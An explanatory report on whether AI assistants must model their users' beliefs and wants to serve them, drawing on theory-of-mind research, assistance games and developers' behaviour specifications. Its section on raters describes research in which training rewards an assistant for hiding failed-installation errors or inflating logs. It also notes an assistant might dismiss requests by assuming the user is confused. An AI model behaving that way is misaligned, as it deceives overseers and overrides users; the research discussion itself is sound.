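# Whether AI assistants need to take their users' perspective to be aligned

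## What it means to take a user's perspective, and to need to

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Alignment research aims to make such systems behave in accordance with human values. In this report, an aligned assistant is one that reliably serves its users' real interests and avoids harming them or others. When people try to do this for one another, they rely on perspective-taking, which means working out what another person believes, wants, intends or needs. Researchers disagree about whether an assistant has to do the same, partly because they use "need", "represent", "empathy" and "theory of mind" in different senses.

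*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind these assistants, "Help me file my tax return." She may want to find a tax adviser, complete the return herself, or learn how filing works, and a good reply to one of these requests is a poor reply to the others. Suppose she wants an adviser only because she mistakenly believes that anybody with two jobs where she lives must use one. Suppose also that she is due a refund. She wants an adviser in the sense that she is trying to get one, but she would stop wanting one if someone corrected her belief. What she needs is whatever she will be worse off without, and that includes the refund, which she cannot ask about because she does not know it exists.

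A request that rests on something the user wrongly believes is a case of belief-reality mismatch. In *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, Hills spells out a starker example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a thirsty man mistakes a bottle of gasoline for gin and wants to drink what is in it. The mistake explains why he would drink, but it gives him no good reason to. If he asks for the bottle, someone who hands it to him does what he asked but fails him. The example also shows that needs differ from beliefs and wants. His belief and want are states of his mind, whereas his need to leave the bottle alone depends on what gasoline does to a human body. A helper who knew exactly what he believed and wanted, but knew nothing about gasoline, would still give it to him.

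### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Perspective-taking depends on a capacity that psychologists call theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff introduced the term in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978), where they said that a creature has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. Today the term means the capacity to attribute mental states and predict behaviour from them, and perspective-taking means applying that capacity to a particular person.

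Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short films of a man in a cage struggling to get bananas that were out of reach. After each film, she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem that involved unloading heavy blocks from a box. Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah attributed to the man a purpose and some knowledge of how to achieve it, but they granted that the experiment could not settle the matter. She might have been completing a sequence familiar from her own life, or choosing what she would do in his place, in which case her choices should stay the same whoever appeared in the film. The same doubt applies to any system that responds aptly to people, because we would expect apt responses from a system that understands minds, but also from one that has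 a good stock of familiar patterns or projects its own case onto everybody.

False beliefs help to separate these possibilities. When a person's beliefs are true, an observer can predict her behaviour just by looking at the world. In 1983 Wimmer and Perner devised a test in which a character's belief is false, and in 1985 Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified it into what Bloom and German (2000) describe as the standard version. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket. Leslie (2000), in *“Theory of Mind” as a Mechanism of Selective Attention*, points out that to reach it the child must attribute to Sally both a desire for the marble and a belief about where it is, and that the child knows this belief to be false. The experimenter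 also asks where the marble was at the start and where it is now, to check that the child followed the story. Most children pass soon after their fourth birthday.

Besides reasoning about Sally's belief, a child taking the test has to keep track of two characters and remember two locations, as Bloom and German note. Leslie describes a control that replaces the belief with a photograph. The child photographs a toy cat on a chair, someone moves the cat to a bed, and the experimenter asks where the cat is in the picture, which lies face down. Three-year-olds typically fail this too, although it doesn't require reasoning about anyone's mind, so their trouble with Sally may come partly from a general difficulty in setting aside what they know to be true. In the 1985 study only 20 per cent of autistic children passed, against 85 per cent of typically developing four-year-olds, and for years psychologists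 took this as evidence that autistic people lack theory of mind. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun, 2024) reports growing doubt about that conclusion, partly because the studies relied on explicit questions.

Their point about questions matters for assistants, however language models score on such stories. A user who thinks she must hire an adviser has a false belief, like Sally, but nobody asks the assistant what she believes. Gurney and colleagues distinguish prompted theory of mind, which a cue sets off, from spontaneous theory of mind, which needs no cue. They imagine an AI shopping assistant whose owner is buying something extravagant. If its developer has primed it to think about waste, it may comment on the budget when the buyer is celebrating a career milestone. Whether the comment is welcome depends on the facts of the purchase,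 since silence could also lead to an overdraft.

### Feelings, and plain facts

In *Cognitive and Affective Perspective-Taking*, Healey and Grossman (2018) distinguish three abilities that are all called empathy in everyday speech: inferring another person's thoughts or beliefs, inferring their emotions, and taking on those emotions oneself ("I feel what you feel"). Only the last is affective empathy. From here on, "perspective-taking" means only the first two. An assistant could in principle infer that a user is frightened of the tax office, and explain the penalties gently for that reason, whether or not it is conscious.

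Empathy and theory of mind, the ability to infer others' mental states, are distinct in people. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, reviews evidence that people who are strong in one are not necessarily strong in the other, and that in psychopathy theory of mind is intact while the tendency to empathize is reduced. Singer also distinguishes compassion from both, defining it as concern for another person and a wish to relieve their suffering, which does not require feeling what they feel. If an assistant has an analogue of any of these, good performance on one is not evidence of the others.

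None of this vocabulary is standard. Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, asked a panel of specialists to agree on a lexicon, but the panel did not agree unanimously on the definition of any term. It preferred "mentalizing" for the general ability to attribute mental states, and reserved "perspective-taking" for attributing them by adopting the other person's point of view. Most of the AI literature has not adopted these definitions, so two papers on "theory of mind" may be about rather different things.

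A second distinction is between mental states and plain facts about a person. A user's kidney disease is a fact about her, whereas her belief that her kidneys are healthy and her hope of avoiding dialysis are mental states. The review *At the heart of human communication* makes a similar distinction, reserving "theory of mind" for thoughts, intentions, emotions and desires, and using "folk psychology" for an understanding of how lasting traits and personal histories affect behaviour. An assistant that knows a user has kidney disease can apply a rule about potassium and give safe dietary advice without attributing any belief to anyone. If a study finds that replies become safer once the model has the user's medical history, that shows the value of knowing facts, but perspective-taking may have played no part. Facts and mental states do interact, though, because whether the user already knows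 her diagnosis affects how an assistant should bring it up.

### What a chat assistant has to go on

Companies build chat assistants in two broad stages. They first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict how passages continue. They then train it on people's ratings of candidate replies, which makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Neither stage requires a separate component for working out what a user believes. Ratings also pool the judgments of many people, and Street suggests that this has a homogenizing effect, which inference about the individual user during a conversation might partly offset.

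In use, the model receives the conversation so far, usually some instructions from the company, and in some products notes from earlier sessions or files the user has shared. A user model is any information about a particular user that shapes the replies, whether it is in a readable note or only in the network's internal activity. That information may be about facts, the user's mental states, or both. Written chat lacks facial expressions and tone of voice, and Street warns that an assistant may misread people as a result. For example, someone who complains about their boss may want help asking for clarification about a project, but an assistant with email access might send a resignation letter instead.

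### Senses of "need" and "represent"

In the strictest sense, an assistant needs perspective-taking if it is logically impossible for it to behave well without it. Debates about animal minds offer a reason to doubt that assistants need it in this sense. Butterfill, in *Tracking and Representing Others' Mental States*, describes a "behaviour reading demon" that has unlimited powers of thought and perfect knowledge of history but no access to mental states, and still predicts what others will do at least as well as any mindreader. If such a demon is conceivable, so is an assistant that treats every user well and has no concept of belief. Butterfill adds that the demon is of little use for learning about real animals, and it is of little use for learning about real software too.

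A more practical claim is that the kind of assistants companies now build, with limited training and computing power, will not reliably behave well unless they model their users' minds. A capable assistant that behaved well without doing so, with unusual users as well as typical ones, would be evidence against this. A still weaker claim is that perspective-taking helps on average, which could be true even if most requests, such as converting miles to kilometres, don't require it. An experiment in which replies improve after the model considers what the user believes would support this last claim but would not settle the stronger ones.

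"Represent" is just as ambiguous. Suppose the assistant answers the tax request by mentioning that people with two jobs may file on their own. In the working notes that many models produce before they reply, it may have written that this user seems to think an adviser is compulsory. That would be an explicit statement of her belief. Even if it wrote no such note, the network's internal activity may differ according to what she believes, in a way that changes the reply, which would be an internal encoding. Or the assistant may tell everyone who asks about tax the same thing, so that its behaviour fits her without depending on what she believes.

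Butterfill's notion of tracking helps with the cases in between. An agent tracks a mental state when some process in the agent depends on that state non-accidentally, and this is possible without representing the state at all. Within limits, an animal can track what a rival sees by representing only the rival's line of sight. An assistant might likewise track a user's mistake through her wording, because people who write "which adviser do I have to use?" tend to have that mistaken belief. An assistant that gives everyone the same stock reply does not track anything. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2011) argues that infants, chimpanzees and scrub-jays could also have a simpler understanding of minds, which would let them pass many supposedly decisive tests without representing beliefs as such.

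Experiments can help narrow the possible explanations of animal behaviour. In one that Butterfill discusses, a competitor watches someone hide food, loses access to the place, and regains it after the food has been moved. To predict what the competitor will do from patterns of behaviour alone, a chimpanzee would have to link events separated by arbitrary stretches of other activity, and Butterfill thinks general-purpose learning in animals probably can't do this. The argument doesn't transfer well to language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and are very good at connecting distant parts of a passage, so a test that rules out pattern-reading in an ape may not rule it out in a model. There is also no accepted definition of a machine theory of mind. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complains that researchers have built partial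 models without first saying what one would be.

Even if an assistant must understand its users to be aligned, one that understood them perfectly might still fail them, just as a con artist can understand a victim and use that understanding to cheat them. Street also points to users who want to hurt somebody else. An assistant that correctly understands such a user's goal has a reason to refuse to help.

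Three views have support. The first is that an assistant cannot reliably help people and avoid harming them unless it models what they believe, want and need. The second is that an assistant can behave well without modelling the user's mind, through good rules, sound training or asking the user. The third is that understanding users is not enough for alignment, and that an assistant can use this understanding against them.

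## The case that assistants must model users' minds

People who think an assistant must model its users' minds often start from language. A request almost never contains everything needed to carry it out, so the listener has to supply the rest. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that listeners do this by expecting speakers to cooperate: to give as much information as the occasion calls for and no more, to avoid saying what they believe is false, to be relevant and to be clear. In one of his examples, someone beside a stalled car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The driver infers that the passer-by thinks the garage is open and has petrol to sell, although he hasn't said so, because his reply would otherwise be irrelevant.

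Grice set out the reasoning that would justify the driver's conclusion. The driver has no reason to think the passer-by has stopped cooperating, and the passer-by could be cooperating only if he believed something beyond what he said. The passer-by knows that the driver can see this and does nothing to stop him from drawing the conclusion, so he intends him to draw it. Nearly every step attributes a thought or an intention to someone. If understanding an ordinary remark takes reasoning of this kind, then an assistant that can't attribute thoughts and intentions can't understand ordinary requests either. For example, a user who pastes in a covering letter and types "can you make this shorter?" has literally asked a yes-or-no question. Answering "yes" or cutting the second half of the letter would fit the user's words, but probably isn't what the user wants.

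Grice's account doesn't quite establish that much, though. He required only that a listener could work out the hidden meaning by such an argument, and he allowed that in practice people may grasp it intuitively. Stock phrases like "can you pass the salt?" are so familiar that a listener could learn the right response without thinking about the speaker. Grice's account supports the first view most strongly when the same words from different speakers call for different responses, as with the request for help with a tax return.

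### What Street hopes for

Street builds on this tradition to describe what theory of mind could do for assistants. One use is goal specification, which means turning a person's vague aim into something definite enough for a machine to pursue. This can go wrong through misspecification, where a system satisfies the objective it was given but does not bring about what the person intended. Designers misspecify objectives, and Street points out that users do too, because people are often poor at explaining their goals to their devices. Older assistants ran on fixed rules that could not adapt to a particular person's needs. A language model that could infer the intention behind a request could help even, and perhaps especially, when the request expressed it badly.

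A second use is in conversation. People adjust what they say to what they think the listener knows and feels, and an assistant could too, by taking a gentler tone with someone in distress, explaining things at the person's level, or leaving out what they already know. A nurse and a newly diagnosed patient who both ask how a diabetes drug works need different answers, mostly because they know different things, and a person's job is only evidence of what they know. Street expects adapting to the listener to be especially valuable in education and when AI systems have to explain how they work to people with different backgrounds.

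The third use Street describes is empathy, in the sense of understanding how somebody feels. This could make assistants better at supporting elderly people, students and people in psychological difficulty.

Street extends the argument from helping the user to avoiding harm to others. When people judge a wrong, they ask what the person who did it believed and intended. If a user asks about a party invitation that never came, an assistant might suggest that there is no cause for a grudge if the friend simply forgot. The user's own intentions also affect whether the assistant should answer at all. A question about which knot is hardest to untie could come from a sailor or from someone who plans to tie a person up, and only the sailor should get an answer. Some AI companies train their models on broad written principles, and one of Anthropic's early principles was to choose the response that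 most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Street suggests that a model could apply such a principle by predicting how each possible reply would affect the thoughts and feelings of everyone concerned.

Street's paper maps out possibilities and reports no experiments. It recommends that researchers find out whether language models already infer users' goals in this way. Street says the benefits depend on how accurate the inferences are and whether the system can turn them into suitable actions, and she also lists risks. Her argument therefore supports the claim that perspective-taking would often help, but it doesn't show that an assistant will behave badly without it.

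### The assistance game

A mathematical argument comes closer to showing that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes a model from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016), which researchers now often call an assistance game. A human and a robot play together and receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's goal, written θ (theta). The human knows θ and the robot doesn't. The robot therefore does best by finding out what the human wants and helping to bring it about. Its source of information is what the human does, and it learns from each action by Bayes' rule:

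P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

P(θ) is the probability the robot assigned to each goal before seeing the action. P(action | θ), the likelihood, is the probability that a human with that goal would take the action. The robot multiplies the two for every possible goal and rescales the results so that they add up to one. An action counts in favour of a goal to the extent that people with that goal would be more likely to take it than people with other goals.

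A robot can't learn anything from a person's behaviour without assuming something about how people with a given goal behave, and that assumption is already a model of the user. A common choice is to assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes slip, with the probability of each option proportional to exp(β × its value to them). If β is 1, a person picks an option worth one point more than its only rival about 73 per cent of the time. If β is 5, they pick it more than 99 per cent of the time. Engineers who set β are making a psychological claim about how reliably people act on their goals. Even an assistant that takes every request literally fits this scheme, since it in effect assumes that people never slip when they ask for what they want.

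In one of the 2016 paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If she considers only her own output, making one of each is never better than making two of the item she values more. But suppose she values both at 0.5. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, and the 92 items are worth 46 to her. If she makes one of each and the robot infers that she cares about both, it makes 50 of each, and the 102 items are worth 51. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

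The signal works only if the robot expects her to choose her action partly to inform the robot. Grice ascribed the same expectation to listeners. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* summarizes the result by saying that it is generally suboptimal in this game for each player to act as if alone, with the human simply pursuing her goal and the robot learning by watching.

The original method for solving such games required a lot of computation. It turns the two-player game into a problem for a single planner, who has to choose in advance what the human will do under every possible goal. With five actions and ten possible goals, the planner has to compare 5¹⁰ plans, or nearly ten million, for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact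 that the human in the game already knows everything relevant. The new method also drops the assumption that she is perfectly rational. In the larger problems it could solve, the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching, which left her better off.

In *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) used a related model to compare a robot that follows a person's orders literally with one that infers her preferences. They showed that when the person is not perfectly rational, the robot that infers her preferences can always do better than the obedient one. They also found that it performs worse when it is wrong about what she cares about or how rational she is, so a robot that models its user badly may be worse than one that does as it is told.

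### Mistaken users

In the standard assistance game, the human may be clumsy or irrational, but she isn't misinformed about her situation, so the game leaves out people like the man who mistakes gasoline for gin. Malik and colleagues' shortcut works because she is what they call a "full information agent".

Suppose a user tells an assistant that manages her files to "delete the old backup". The assistant has checked the disk and found that the newer backup is incomplete. The user may want to free up space and keep her data safe, or she may want the data gone. Before she spoke, the assistant put the probability of the first goal at 95 per cent and of the second at 5 per cent. Assume that someone who wanted the data gone would make this request half the time. If the assistant takes for granted that the user knows what it knows, it should think someone who wanted the data safe would almost never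 make the request, because nobody with that goal would knowingly delete the only complete copy. Say it puts the chance at 1 per cent, to allow for slips. Bayes' rule then weighs 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 for the first goal against 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for the second, so the assistant concludes, with about 72 per cent confidence, that she wants the data gone, and it deletes the only complete copy.

Now suppose the assistant accounts for her belief, written b, that the newer backup is complete. Someone who wants her data safe and believes b has good reason to delete the old copy, so the likelihood for that goal rises from 1 per cent to, say, 50 per cent. The weights become 0.475 and 0.025, and the probability that she wants the data safe returns to 95 per cent. The prior, the request and the facts about the disk are the same in both cases, and only the assumption about what she believes has changed.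 This is why defenders of the first view say that the likelihood has to be P(action | θ, b). When the assistant doesn't know what the user believes, it has to weight each possible belief by its probability.

The same reasoning applies to the people who write an AI system's objectives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. This method treats the written objective as evidence of what its designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. The written objective is poor evidence about what to do in situations the designer never considered. In experiments, the method made undesirable behaviour less likely.

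Adding beliefs to the model also makes actions harder to interpret, because different combinations of goal and belief can explain the same action. A man who reaches for a bottle of gasoline may want gasoline, or he may want gin and think the bottle contains it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that observers cannot infer what someone wants from her behaviour alone, even if they favour simple explanations, unless they assume something about how she falls short of perfect rationality. Those who think modelling is necessary can take this as support, since the missing assumptions have to be about people's minds. But the result also means that an assistant could explain away any request it disagreed with by assuming that the user was confused.

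### Raters who cannot see everything

Beliefs matter in training too, because the people who rate candidate replies can judge only what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the consequences. For example, an assistant might install software while the rater sees only a log of its work. If the installation fails and the assistant has sent the error messages somewhere the rater can't see, the log looks clean and the attempt gets a good rating. Training that treats this rating as though the rater had seen everything will reward hiding errors.

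Lang and colleagues modelled a rater who tends to prefer whichever attempt she believes went better, and they proved conditions under which ordinary training leads to at least one of two failures. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its performance look better than it is. In overjustification, the system hurts its performance to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with detail that proves it did the job but slows the work down. Both happen because training on the ratings maximizes how good the rater believes the work is, which can differ from how good it is.

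They then asked whether the designers could recover the rater's real goal if they knew what she could see and how she formed her beliefs. Sometimes the designers could, because her ratings would determine how much she values each outcome, except for a constant added to every value, which doesn't affect any choice. In other realistic cases, the ratings fit several different goals, and more ratings of the same kind would not show which one is hers. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré explored how to do without an exact model of the rater's beliefs. They tentatively propose using a language model's internal activity as a proxy for evaluators' beliefs.

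These results partly support the first view, because they show that ignoring what raters believe can teach a system to mislead them. However, the designers of the training, rather than the assistant, could model those beliefs, and they would be modelling paid raters rather than the users of the finished product. Such training might make an assistant honest about failed installations even if it never works out what its user believes.

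### Should the assistant delete the backup?

In a variant of the earlier example, the user says "delete the old backup", but the assistant can't inspect the newer one. It is confident that she wants her data safe and that she believes the newer backup is complete. Her belief is true with probability p. If it is true, deleting the old copy is worth 10 points to her because it frees the space she wanted. If it is false, deleting destroys data she can't recover, a loss of 100 points. Asking first would take time worth 1 point to her, and would prevent the loss if the question revealed the mistake.

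At p = 0.8, deleting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, while asking first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. The assistant should therefore ask, even though she is probably right about the backup and her instruction was clear.

Compared with not asking, asking always loses her 1 point but saves her 100 whenever her belief is false. The 10 points she gains by freeing the space don't affect the comparison. Asking is therefore better whenever the chance that her belief is false is above 1 per cent. In general, the threshold is the points lost by asking divided by the points asking saves when the belief is false. If the old backup held only files she could download again, and losing them would take away only 2 points, the assistant should ask only if the chance of a mistake were above 50 per cent. This is why a good assistant converts miles to kilometres without asking for confirmation.

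The example also assumes that asking works, which depends on the question. A user with a false belief will often answer yes to "Are you sure?" because she is sure. Suppose nine in ten mistaken users would say yes. The question then prevents only a tenth of the losses, and is worth asking only if the chance of a mistake is above 10 per cent. "Have you checked that the newer backup finished?" would catch far more of these mistakes, but whoever chooses that question must first think of what she might be wrong about. That might be the assistant during the conversation, or a programmer who wrote the question into the software years earlier.

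### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

The leading developers now tell their models to infer more than the literal request. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that as models get smarter and take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. The revision centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

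*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new spec's most direct passage on inferring what users want. In it, OpenAI objects to models that follow instructions only literally or optimize for immediate approval, because they fail people in situations those people did not anticipate. It objects equally to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which it calls a threat to human agency. The model should consider what the user appears to want now and how she might respond to relevant information, consequences she has overlooked, or a chance to think further. If she is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it later, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

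In the backup example, this means the assistant should work out that she probably wouldn't want the deletion if she knew the newer copy was incomplete, tell her so, and leave the choice to her. It may use its estimate of θ and b to decide what to tell her, but not to overrule her. Mowshowitz thinks many of the document's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do when the considerations really conflict.

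Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its model Claude. It says Claude should attend to several layers of what a user wants, starting with her immediate desires, which it should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content rewritten. Claude should also consider the final goals behind a request. A programmer who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. It should also follow standards the user would not think to mention, such as staying in the programming language she is already using.

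Anthropic adds respect for people's right to make their own decisions and concern for their wellbeing, including long-term flourishing. If a user mentions that her boss will fire her unless she fixes the code, Claude might notice her stress and consider whether to address it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns against going too far. Claude should not assume too much about what a person "really" wants, should avoid paternalism, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

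The two companies' aims for their models are thus close to the first view. Their documents are evidence of those aims, not of how the models behave, and OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 *Model Spec* that its products did not yet fully reflect the document. The documents also leave open whether the inference has to be about the individual user, since Anthropic also advises Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that would be best across all of them.

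### This user, or users in general

The backup example needs a value for p but doesn't specify whose p to use. Suppose 1,000 people tell the assistant to delete an old backup. 900 of them have already checked the newer one, and only 0.2 per cent of this group are mistaken. The other 100 haven't checked, and 20 per cent of them are mistaken. Overall, about 2.2 per cent of the 1,000 are mistaken. That is above the 1 per cent threshold, so an assistant that can't tell the two groups apart should ask everybody. Asking everybody is worth about 8.8 points per person on average, compared with 7.6 for deleting without asking. An assistant that could tell the groups apart, and asked only the people who hadn't checked, would average about 9.5. With these numbers, most of the improvement over deleting without asking comes from asking everybody, which doesn't require telling users apart.

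If instead 990 of the 1,000 users have checked and ten have not, only about 0.4 per cent are mistaken overall, and the best single rule is to delete without asking. That rule does well on average, but for the ten who did not check, the expected result is still the −12 of the original calculation, and about two of them lose their data. To serve all its users reliably, including unusual ones, an assistant needs some way to identify those ten. It might use information about their minds, such as a remark showing that someone is only assuming the newer backup worked. It might also use a computer record showing that nobody has opened the newer backup since it was made, which it could act on without attributing a belief to anyone.

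## The case that assistants can do without a model of the user's mind

Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete an old backup. If the assistant checks whether anyone has opened the newer one, and asks her before deleting the old one if nobody has, it can protect her from a mistaken belief without knowing she holds it. People who doubt that assistants need to model minds think a lot of good assistance could work this way. They have proposed several alternatives to modeling the user's mind: learned responses to the right cues, asking questions, professional standards, a policy for everyone who sends the same message, and a general aim of leaving people with more options.

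### Responding to the right cues

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, argue that researchers should define a capability by the problem it solves, not by how a system solves it. For theory of mind, the problem is to act to suit a particular partner. They point out that a system could do this without any description of the partner's mental state, by responding to something else perfectly correlated with what the partner is thinking. If the system's predictions are correct, they see no practical difference between this and a theory of mind.

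Support for this view comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Model-based methods learn how the world responds to actions and use that knowledge to plan. Model-free methods learn directly what to do in each situation. Either kind of method can produce any behaviour the other can. A model-based assistant might estimate what a user believes, predict how she would take each possible reply, and send the best one. In principle, someone could list every possible conversation together with the reply this assistant would send. A second assistant that looked up its replies in the list would behave identically without estimating anyone's beliefs.

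Nobody could write the list, though. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible twenty-word messages. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the examples in any training set, so an assistant has to extend what it has learned to new conversations. Two methods capable of the same behaviour may differ greatly in how easily they learn it. Riemer and colleagues themselves note that systems commonly learn a model of their partners, and that this helps stabilize learning. They also note that companies don't keep retraining a language model for each user, so it has to adapt within the conversation. If someone asks about her taxes just once, the assistant has very little to learn from by trial and error.

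Correlations between what users say and what they believe also sometimes fail. Most people who ask "which adviser do I have to use?" may wrongly believe that the law requires one, but a user whose divorce settlement does require one could ask in the same words. An assistant that responded only to the wording would correct a mistake she hasn't made. To answer both users well, it has to respond to whatever else in the conversation distinguishes them. The more reliably it adapts its replies to what each user believes, the more information about that belief it must be using, and that information amounts to a user model. Some theorems even state that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their environment, whether or not anyone designed one in. Riemer and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason not to insist on an explicit, separate description of the user's mind, but it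 doesn't show that an assistant could ignore differences between users' minds and still treat them all well.

### Asking instead of guessing

An assistant that can ask a user what she thinks doesn't have to guess. Good evidence suggests that people, at least, guess badly. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments on whether imagining yourself in another person's position helps you understand that person. They use "perspective taking" to mean only this kind of imagining, not every way of working out what someone thinks. Participants tried to read emotions from faces and postures, tell fake smiles from real ones, spot lies, and predict their partners' tastes. In a preliminary survey, about 68 per cent of people expected that imagining the other person's point of view would improve accuracy. Across all the experiments, it slightly reduced accuracy, by 0.23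 standard deviations. People who tried it tended to rely less on their own opinions, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. Married couples often have similar tastes, for example, so a husband who ignores his own when predicting his wife's may be discarding useful evidence.

In the last experiment, people who had been with their partners for an average of ten years predicted their partner's answers to 20 opinion questions. Those given no special instructions got 4.9 exactly right on average, and those who tried to imagine being their partner got 3.95. That difference could be due to chance, but the second group's predictions were also significantly further off on average. Those who had first discussed the questions with their partner got 8.6. Participants thought they had got nearly 14 right on average, and this estimate did not differ reliably between the groups, so they seemed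 unaware of how much talking had helped. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people perceive minds, suggests that the most widely effective way to be accurate about another person's mind is to get their perspective directly instead of inferring it.

This evidence supports asking people what they think, but it doesn't show that people can do without an idea of what the other person thinks. The participants with no special instructions were also guessing at their partners' minds. Conversation gave people a better idea of what their partners thought. Likewise, an assistant that asks a user what she wants and uses her answer has a model of her, which it got from what she told it.

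Conversation also helped only with the questions the couples had discussed. Participants who discussed half of the questions did as well on that half as people who had discussed all of them, but did no better on the rest than people who had discussed none. The questions were deliberately unrelated, so one answer could reveal little about the others. The couples also discussed the survey's own questions, so, unlike an assistant, they didn't need to work out what to talk about.

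Researchers call finding out what someone wants preference elicitation. One standard method is to ask the question whose answer will, on average, remove the most uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and the toss of a fair coin has one bit. Suppose a user writes "Help me file my tax return," and the assistant thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she wants an adviser, a 40 per cent chance that she wants to complete the return herself, and a 10 per cent chance that she wants to learn how filing works. Asking "Are you looking for an adviser?" would remove 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking "Do you just want to learn how filing works?" would remove only 0.47, because the answer is probably no. If the chances were instead 5, 50 and 45 per cent, the first question would remove 0.29 bits and the second 0.99. Which question is better therefore depends on what the assistant already thinks she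 is likely to want.

An assistant can ask an open question, such as "What would you like help with?", without a model of the user's mind. But the user can answer only with what she knows. If she thinks the law requires an adviser, she will ask for one, and she won't ask about a refund she hasn't heard of.

Questions also take up people's time. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues observe that clarifying questions interrupt people and can make an assistant feel burdensome. Anthropic's list of habits that make Claude annoying and less useful includes asking more questions than necessary when it carries out simple tasks for someone. Some experiments have found that asking more questions can lower an assistant's scores on a task. An assistant that relies on asking therefore has to judge when it has probably misunderstood someone, which requires some estimate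 of what that person has left unsaid.

### Following the norms of a role

A pharmacist can serve hundreds of strangers well while learning very little about what any of them thinks. She checks the dose and asks what other medicines they take. When someone collects a preventer inhaler, which patients use every day to control asthma, she explains that it won't relieve an attack. Some patients assume it will, but she doesn't need to know which ones, because telling everyone corrects those who are wrong and takes only a few seconds of the others' time. Somebody had to notice this common mistake originally, but the pharmacist can follow the practice without working it out herself.

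In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) propose norms of this kind as the target for AI systems. They reject the usual target, an individual's preferences, for several reasons. Preferences change, and they can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. People facing a hard choice may have no settled preference, and some people want things nobody should help them get. They argue that a system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant.

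Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that training on human ratings already works this way, whatever developers call it. A rater who compares two replies is usually judging which better meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, not which she would like to receive. The model learns an approximation of that standard from her judgments. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) endorses this reading and points out a weakness of the method: developers collect the judgments at one time, and the model keeps following them while its users and the world change.

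Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't assume it knows a person's preferences for certain. When someone faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is best. It understands and respects her values, which can take priority over what she is asking for now. It might also try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt others out of anger. Much of this would be impossible for an assistant that knew nothing about the person's mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such systems would still have to learn each user's preferences, but they treat that as a separate task from learning how to help someone given those preferences. They suggest that a structured model of human decision-making could serve as the assistant's "theory-of-mind", though they allow that such a model may be unnecessary.

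The pharmacist's norms require the same of her. Suppose a patient listens to the standard explanation and says, "Good, I'll leave my other inhaler at home, then." The other inhaler is the one that relieves attacks. A pharmacist who said nothing would have given all the standard advice and still failed at her job, because part of that job is noticing when a patient has misunderstood.

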